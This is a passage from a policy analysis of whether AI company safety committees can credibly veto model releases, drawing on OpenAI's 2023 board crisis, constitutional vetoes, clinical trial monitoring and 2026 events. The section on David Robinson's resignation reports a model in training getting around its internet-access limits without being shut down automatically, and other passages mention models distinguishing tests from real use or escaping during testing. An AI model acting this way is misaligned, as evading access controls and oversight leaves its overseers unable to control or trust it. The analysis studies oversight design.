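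The directors also had no replacement the staff would accept. Murati had less than a day to prepare, and Shear arrived on the third day of the crisis. Over the weekend, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but Sutskever testified that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. He recalled that the other directors supported the idea more than he did. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has publicly denied this.

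The board's short explanation weakened its position, because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation presented without evidence. The directors had 52 pages of evidence, but they had spoken to so few of the people mentioned in it that they might have struggled to defend it in public.

### How far does the comparison with constitutions hold?

Voters or judges made the final decision after Iceland's president refused a law, Kerr dismissed Whitlam and Jack blocked the Scottish gender bill. At OpenAI, the staff, Microsoft and the investors decided the outcome. Most of them stood to gain or lose money from it, and the rest of humanity, which OpenAI is meant to benefit, had no say.

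The biggest difference is that OpenAI's staff could leave and take much of the company's value to Microsoft, while Australian officials who resented Kerr had no similar option. The OpenAI dispute also ended much sooner. Its directors gave in on the fifth day, whereas Australians voted a month after Whitlam's dismissal. Clear legal authority helped Jack because a judge had time to rule on it, but it did little for OpenAI's directors because their opponents did not need to win in court.

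Other parts of the comparison fit well. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together, as Norway's ministers did in 1905. John Kerr, the governor-general who dismissed Australia's prime minister in 1975, acted by surprise, as OpenAI's board did, but he had a replacement ready. The result at OpenAI also resembled Norway's, where the king's veto stayed in the constitution but he lost the throne. OpenAI's board kept its power to dismiss the chief executive, but most of the directors who had used it left.

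A veto on one model would probably meet less resistance than Altman's dismissal did. Staff who would revolt to save their employer might accept a two-month delay, and some would welcome it. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and it's hard to imagine 97% of the staff threatening to resign if the safety committee had ordered the company to withhold that model. The events of 2023 are a better guide to what would happen if a dispute over a model turned into a dispute over who runs the company.

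### Was the board's power broken?

The power to dismiss Altman is weaker in practice than it looked in October 2023. Three of the four directors who used it lost their seats, and Altman was back on the board within four months. No later board is known to have tried again, possibly because none wanted to. Taylor testified in 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" with the directors and had exceeded his expectations, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

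A second attempt to dismiss Altman would now put far more money at risk. By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its value in the 2023 share sale, and Brockman alone held shares worth around $30 billion. But the same growth would make it harder for a partner to take in the staff. If the cost of hiring them had risen in line with OpenAI's value, Microsoft's $25 billion would now be roughly $250 billion. Employees could still leave for various competitors, but that is a less attractive threat than moving together to one company.

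Altman also had to make concessions in 2023 that a powerless board could not have won. He gave up his board seat and accepted an inquiry under directors who could have turned against him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers too risky a choice and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry." Altman accepted Summers anyway to get a deal.

D'Angelo's position is another reason to doubt that the board was completely defeated. He voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and later joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

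### Did the power pass to other hands?

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, yet Altman asked its executives about possible directors while negotiating his return. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that they had discussed 14 candidates. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports that he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella had also signalled on the Monday of the crisis that Microsoft would want more say in how OpenAI was governed.

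Nadella testified that these were suggestions the board could have ignored. Altman went ahead with Summers despite Smith's objection, which supports Nadella's account. But Altman also asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" the final list, which suggests he didn't feel free to ignore their advice.

Some of Microsoft's influence predated the crisis. Under a 2019 agreement, major changes to OpenAI's structure needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft used that power in negotiating the 2025 restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that it received 27% of the new company.

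Before the restructuring, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, according to OpenAI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the models until 2032 either way. The board therefore lost a way to put pressure on its most important partner. Microsoft made concessions too, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new cloud computing. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon.

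The staff's threat to leave worked in 2023 because nearly all of them wanted Altman back, but a few worried researchers can't stop a release that way. The attorneys general of California and Delaware gained influence through their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, though neither chooses the company's directors or decides which models it releases.

OpenAI's board shares its authority more than it once did, but nobody who gained influence took over the job of stopping unsafe models. Microsoft's executives screened board candidates partly for commercial conflicts. When a lawyer asked Satya Nadella why none of the candidates he suggested had a background in safety, he answered that he did not think safety was the problem. If a safety veto survives at OpenAI, it still belongs mainly to the Safety and Security Committee.

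### Did OpenAI rebuild it on firmer ground?

OpenAI's first reforms did little to restore the board's independence. In March 2024, the company announced a whistleblower hotline, stricter rules on conflicts of interest and a committee to look after its mission. These were sensible changes, but Altman, whom the board was supposed to oversee, also rejoined it that month. When the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two months later, Altman was one of the committee's leaders.

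The later changes, Altman's departure from the Safety and Security Committee and the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, were more substantial. The board also regained technical expertise. It had lost its leading AI scientist when Sutskever left, and the first three directors to join in 2024 came from philanthropy, entertainment and retail. Zico Kolter joined later that year and Paul Christiano in 2026, so the committee now has two members who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical points.

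The events of 2026 are only weak evidence that the rebuilding worked. Management accepted both delays the committee requested, which was more cooperation than Toner described under the old board. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee influenced the year's larger decisions.

The failed dismissal in 2023 has probably weakened the board's threat to fire Altman for as long as most of the staff support him. It did less lasting harm to the board's control over models, because OpenAI has since separated the power to stop a release from the power to fire the chief executive. Directors who distrusted Altman in 2023 had no working procedure for holding back a model, and they went straight to the most drastic step, firing him. The safety committee can now stop a release and leave Altman in his job, which gives the staff much less reason to revolt.

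If management ignored the committee, California could go to court, so the directors would no longer have to enforce its decisions alone. But a lawsuit could easily take longer than a product launch. The Foundation's directors might then have to choose between accepting the release and trying to dismiss Altman again.

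## What keeps a rarely used veto credible, and do AI companies provide it?

Judging by the deterrence model and the constitutional cases, a veto that its holder seldom uses needs six things to stay credible.

1. The holder learns of problems in time. In the model, a committee that rarely hears of problems deters nobody, however willing it is to act.
2. The trigger is clear. Alister Jack's block on the Scottish gender bill survived in court because section 35 set conditions that he could show he had met.
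3. The proposer obeys the order. Belgium's ministers got around King Baudouin's refusal within days.
4. Nobody can easily remove the holder or the power. Sir John Kerr gave Gough Whitlam no warning partly because Whitlam could have had him replaced.
5. Using the veto is not ruinous. OpenAI's directors gave in to Sam Altman's supporters in 2023 because they were about to lose nearly all the staff.
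6. Someone outside will back the holder. Iceland's president had the voters behind him, but the federal government approved the bill that Saskatchewan's lieutenant-governor had held back.

Some of these conditions can make up for others. A state that is ready to sue can protect a committee whose members are easy to replace, and Monaco's prince needed no outside support because he governs the country himself. But nothing makes up for not knowing about problems. A committee that hears of only one problem in five can stop at most a fifth of them, even if it always acts and always gets its way.

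| Condition | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Anthropic's board and trust | Google DeepMind's review bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in time | Partly. It can demand reports, but it relies on management and staff to know what to ask for | Partly. They get regular briefings and Risk Reports, sometimes after the executives have decided | Probably. Members work inside the company, but outsiders can't see what reaches them |
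| Clear trigger | Partly. It can halt any release over safety, but nothing says when it must, and the effect of its silence is unclear | Weak. Their approval right applies only if marginal risk plays "a major role", which an executive may judge | Fairly good. A model at a critical capability level needs an approved safety case before general release |
| Order obeyed | Probably. Management accepted two delays, but nobody knows what it would do if it disagreed | Unknown. No public record shows them withholding approval | Unknown. No public record shows a refusal that top management opposed |
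| Hard to remove | Weak. The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after telling California | Mixed. Trustees choose their successors, but the board can delete the approval right | Weak. The company sets up the bodies and chooses their members |
| Not ruinous to use | Fairly good. A delay leaves Altman in his job | Mixed. Withholding approval is cheap, but replacing directors or the chief executive is not | Unknown. Google can afford a delay, but members may be risking their careers |
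| Outside backing | Fairly good. California can sue, though it may not hear of a halt | Weak. No known agreement with a state protects the approval right | Weak. No known outsider has a duty to support them |

No company does well on every condition, but each has something the others could copy: DeepMind's approval rule, Anthropic's system of trustees who choose their own successors, and OpenAI's agreement with a state.

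OpenAI's committee has the broadest power of the three, so its most serious weakness is probably a lack of information. Three events in 2026 made that weakness easier to see.

### The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

In early October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni had worked on that investigation and on commitments between companies to keep models' written reasoning useful to the people monitoring it. Jasmine Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release.

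On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, another OpenAI body. They wrote that the company's rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

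The letter also denied that any of them had leaked information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. It mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation OpenAI had never put to them.

The next day, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI also denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He considered talking to METR part of his job.

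OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly right if the company wrote stricter rules during the investigation and judged earlier conduct by them. OpenAI also has good reason to guard its secrets, since some of its models can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the type of information matters greatly in judging such a drastic step.

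For the committee, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Its members can learn about a problem from management's reports, from an employee who speaks up, or from an outside evaluator. If employees now think they could lose their jobs over a misjudged conversation, they may stop speaking up and fewer will be willing to talk to evaluators, which would leave the committee with little besides management's reports.

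The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The committee could press for both. It could also ask to see the investigation's findings and interview the three researchers, which would show other employees that writing to it is worthwhile. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has done so.

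There is some evidence that fear had not silenced staff before the firings. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, and Balesni was already discussing his work with directors. The committee therefore had a chance to hear from worried employees, but it is unclear how much of that openness remains.

### David Robinson's resignation and the preparedness team

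David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for OpenAI's launches, resigned the same week the firings became public. He had also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, so he knew unusually well what the company said about risk internally and publicly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding the problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting larger as models improve.

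爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, reports that Robinson described a model in training that got around its limits on internet access after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The monitoring system alerted employees in time but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. A committee that hears about such a failure at its next meeting can investigate the cause, but it is too late to intervene.

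Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. He wanted AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup used in nuclear power. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". If he is right about his colleagues, the committee may be getting reports from people who are very good at testing models but have never run a system designed to prevent rare disasters. The committee could hire its own advisers from aviation, nuclear power or finance without waiting for management to change the company's culture.

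Some readers dismissed the essay because Robinson had waited until he had made his money at OpenAI. His timing is a reason to ask about his motives, but it is little evidence of whether the monitoring system failed. It also suggests that a committee shouldn't rely on resignations to learn what employees think, since people who still need their jobs or have unvested shares will often keep quiet.

OpenAI denies the Financial Times's report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, but the two sides agree on much of the new arrangement. Constantin reports that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

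This could give the committee better information on each subject, because experts in biology, for example, know more about biology than a general team does. But it might make it easier to miss a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at improving itself but worrying because it can do both. Much of what the committee hears may then also pass through one manager. The committee should therefore talk to the subject leaders separately and ask each what the others might be missing.

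OpenAI's safety staff have also changed often. According to Gizmodo, Jan Leike left and the Superalignment team ended in May 2024, Miles Brundage left that October, and the Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026. After changes like these, a committee member who has spent a year learning whom to trust may have to start again. However, people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and a reorganisation need not reduce the amount of safety work.

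### How trial monitoring committees stop trials

Medicine has decades of experience with part-time committees that can interrupt an expensive project. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company paying for the trial. The committee reviews the results as they come in and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company makes the final decision, so the committee has less formal power than OpenAI's.

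In practice, a recommendation to stop can be very hard to resist. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. At the end of November its chief executive told investors the drug would be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later, the monitoring committee reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Within a day Pfizer ended the trial and gave up on the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

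Three features help explain why Pfizer gave in so quickly. The committee knew more than management, because companies normally don't see a trial's interim results, so that they can't bias it. Committees and companies also usually agree in advance on what results would justify stopping, which makes bad results harder to explain away. And if Pfizer had carried on, the US drug regulator could have ordered a halt and patients' families could have sued.

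The committee did badly on some of the other conditions. Its recommendation was not binding, and companies that fund trials commonly choose and pay the members of the monitoring committees. This suggests that better information and outside support can matter more than a formal right to give orders. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has a strong right to halt a release but less information than the managers it oversees.

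Monitoring committees also depend on having someone outside the company to tell. In March 2021, the committee for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial in the United States thought the company had announced outdated results. It wrote to the company and to US health officials, who made the concern public within hours. Two days later, AstraZeneca lowered its estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness from 79% to 76%. The change was small, and some scientists thought such a public dispute would damage confidence in a good vaccine, so this kind of outside support has a drawback.

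Rebecca Williams and colleagues looked at 7,646 clinical trials with results in the US government's trial registry in 2013. Of these, 905 (about 12%) had stopped early, but only 193 (about 2.5%) had stopped because of the data they produced. Those 193 include trials of treatments that worked so well, or so poorly, that there was no point in continuing. Most of the other trials that stopped early did so for practical reasons, such as too few patients.

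These figures give a rough idea of how much an empty veto record can show. If a good safety committee stopped 2.5% of the models it reviewed, it would approve 12 in a row about 74% of the time and 40 in a row about 36%. A dozen releases without a refusal would therefore be normal even for a committee doing its job. The right rate for frontier models may be much higher or lower than for medical trials, so the numbers can't show that OpenAI's committee is doing well.

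An AI company's safety committee has weaker evidence than a clinical trial's monitoring committee, which can count deaths in two similar groups of patients. The safety committee has to judge the risk of a disaster that has not happened, using tests that a model may be able to distinguish from real use. It will rarely have a result as clear as 82 deaths in one group against 51 in the other, and if it waits for one, it will have failed to prevent the harm.

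### Repairs to a safety veto

The most useful change would probably be to require the committee's approval for each release, so that a release can't go ahead if the committee doesn't respond. Medical research in the United States uses both this rule and a weaker one. An ethics committee must approve a drug trial before it begins and review it at least once a year, while the drug regulator has 30 days to object to a trial of a new drug, after which the company may start. OpenAI could require approval by publishing the approval right it has already promised the SSC and stating that no release can go ahead without a recorded vote.

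An approval should also expire, perhaps after six months or when the company gives a model powerful new tools. The committee would then have to review models already in use again. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India shows that people can skip an approval rule, so the software that releases a model should not run without the committee's sign-off.

A short suspensive veto would address the fear of starting a fight. For example, any two committee members could delay a release by 30 days without proving that the model is dangerous, while a longer halt would require a majority and written reasons. The House of Lords' power to delay bills shows that a delay can change the outcome if support for a proposal is already weakening. A delay would do less against a determined company, and management might learn to submit every model 30 days early, though even that would be an improvement because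 the committee would have an extra month to review each model.

Small, regular uses of the veto would keep everyone used to it. The research on presidents found that early vetoes can build a reputation that reduces the need for later ones, and monitoring committees meet on a schedule whether or not anything is wrong. But a committee that has to refuse something every year will soon start inventing objections.

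Drills avoid that problem. The committee could order a halt to an unimportant training run without warning and time how long the company takes to stop it. Such a drill might have revealed that the monitoring system in Robinson's example would not shut the model down. Drills test whether the staff and software respond to an order, but they can't show how management would respond if billions of dollars depended on the model.

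A company could also publish how many releases its committee delayed or refused each year, and give short reasons a few months later, so that employees and new executives would know the veto is real. Someone would have to enforce such rules. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues followed 1,017 clinical trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved, and found that about a quarter ended early. The researchers running them had reported only 38% of those early endings to the ethics committees. AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to stay silent than most doctors who run trials do.

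Publication could also make management more defensive, since every refusal would become a news story. Publishing only the number of refusals each year would reduce this risk and still show whether anyone ever uses the veto.

Fixed terms would help protect committee members from removal. If members served for, say, four years and the Foundation's board could dismiss them only for misconduct, they would not need to act by surprise, as Kerr did, to avoid being removed first. The evidence for this change is weaker, because monitoring committees have managed without much formal protection. Fixed terms would also protect lazy or incompetent members, and they would help little if the board could keep the members but take away their powers.

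All these repairs would be rules that a company makes for itself and can later change. Of those listed, only an outside enforcer could protect the others from such changes.

### What the law requires, and what Dario Amodei wants it to require

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require a safety committee or give anyone inside a company a veto.

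The law's most useful provisions for a veto holder cover the reporting of dangers. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and must pass these reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. They can't punish these staff for reporting such a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably have given Korbak little protection for conversations with METR alone. A quarterly report may also arrive after a launch. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and two further models within a month.

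New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill closest to a veto.

The European Union goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its code of practice, under which companies should have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee the most serious risks, and should not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kolter has also used the word "request" for what OpenAI's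 committee does, but the Commission has published a penalty for refusing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a stronger system for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposed law would combine risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

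This would fill the largest gap in the companies' own arrangements. Management could not remove the veto holder or rewrite its powers, and the veto would cover training as well as release. Embedded evaluators could tell the government about problems that a company's directors had not heard of. Jackson (2026) argues for a similar change in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The piece credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made the decision at all.

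Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training Anthropic's next model. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. But the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, and less than half the 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. Nothing public suggests that the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for either measure, so both look like further examples of management restraining itself.

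David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit. In September he had argued that AI companies should slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should keep them in check instead of a system of government approval (described in Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

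Sacks has a point about the companies' interests. Audits, embedded evaluators and long waits burden an established company less, relative to its size, than a new competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the very largest training runs. A government that can block training could also favour the companies it likes. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring published reasons and letting courts review them, as section 35 of the Scotland Act does.

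Liability is a poor substitute for a veto when the harm could be irreversible or larger than the company's assets, because a court can only act afterwards. But liability would give management more reason to listen to a safety committee, even if the law gave the committee no new powers. If a chief executive ignored the committee's objection and the model then hurt people, the committee's minutes would be strong evidence against the company.

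Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei asks for too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which would probably require an agreement with China. A national veto could not secure that agreement by itself.

A government veto could also fall into disuse. Officials who want their country to win the AI race, or who have praised the company, may let one doubtful model through and then another. Canada's disallowance power fell into disuse even though the national government held it. Officials would need good information, a clear trigger and protection from dismissal as much as committee members do.

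### The case against stronger vetoes

Critics can fairly ask why five part-time directors should be able to withhold a product that hundreds of millions of people might use. Nobody elected them, their meetings are secret, and a wrong refusal also harms people. For example, a model that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so a two-month delay leaves those flaws open for longer.

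Neither the committee nor the chief executive is elected, and the chief executive gains far more from a release than a committee member does from a delay, so both need supervision. The best response is to hold the committee accountable for its vetoes by requiring written reasons and ending a long halt on a set date unless the committee renews it. These limits would reduce the committee's formal power but might make its members more willing to use the veto.

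A second worry is that a committee with more to approve will approve it by habit. If every release needs a vote, members may spend their time on dozens of minor updates and give a dangerous model no more time than the rest. Management may also become less careful, because it can share the blame with the committee if something goes wrong. Both dangers are a good reason to limit the approval rule to new frontier models and major new abilities. Management should also have to sign its own statement that a model is safe before the committee sees it, so that both are responsible for the decision.

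The hardest objection is that if OpenAI's committee holds back a model for three months, customers can switch to a competitor that may be less careful. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after losing GPT-6.1 Astra, and thinks that companies further behind have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. A committee that cares about the world, and not just its own company's conduct, has to consider this.

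The objection is weaker when the delay is short or the company has other good models to sell, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The objection also assumes that the danger comes mainly from whichever company leads the market. If a model might escape during testing or help someone build a weapon, releasing it adds danger whatever competitors do.

But the objection is often right about a long halt at a company that is losing ground. A company's veto can stop only that company from doing something reckless. The committee's members would know this when they voted, and so would managers trying to guess whether the committee would dare to use its veto. That is a reason to want the same rule for every frontier developer, because a committee would find it much easier to say no if its competitors had to wait as well.
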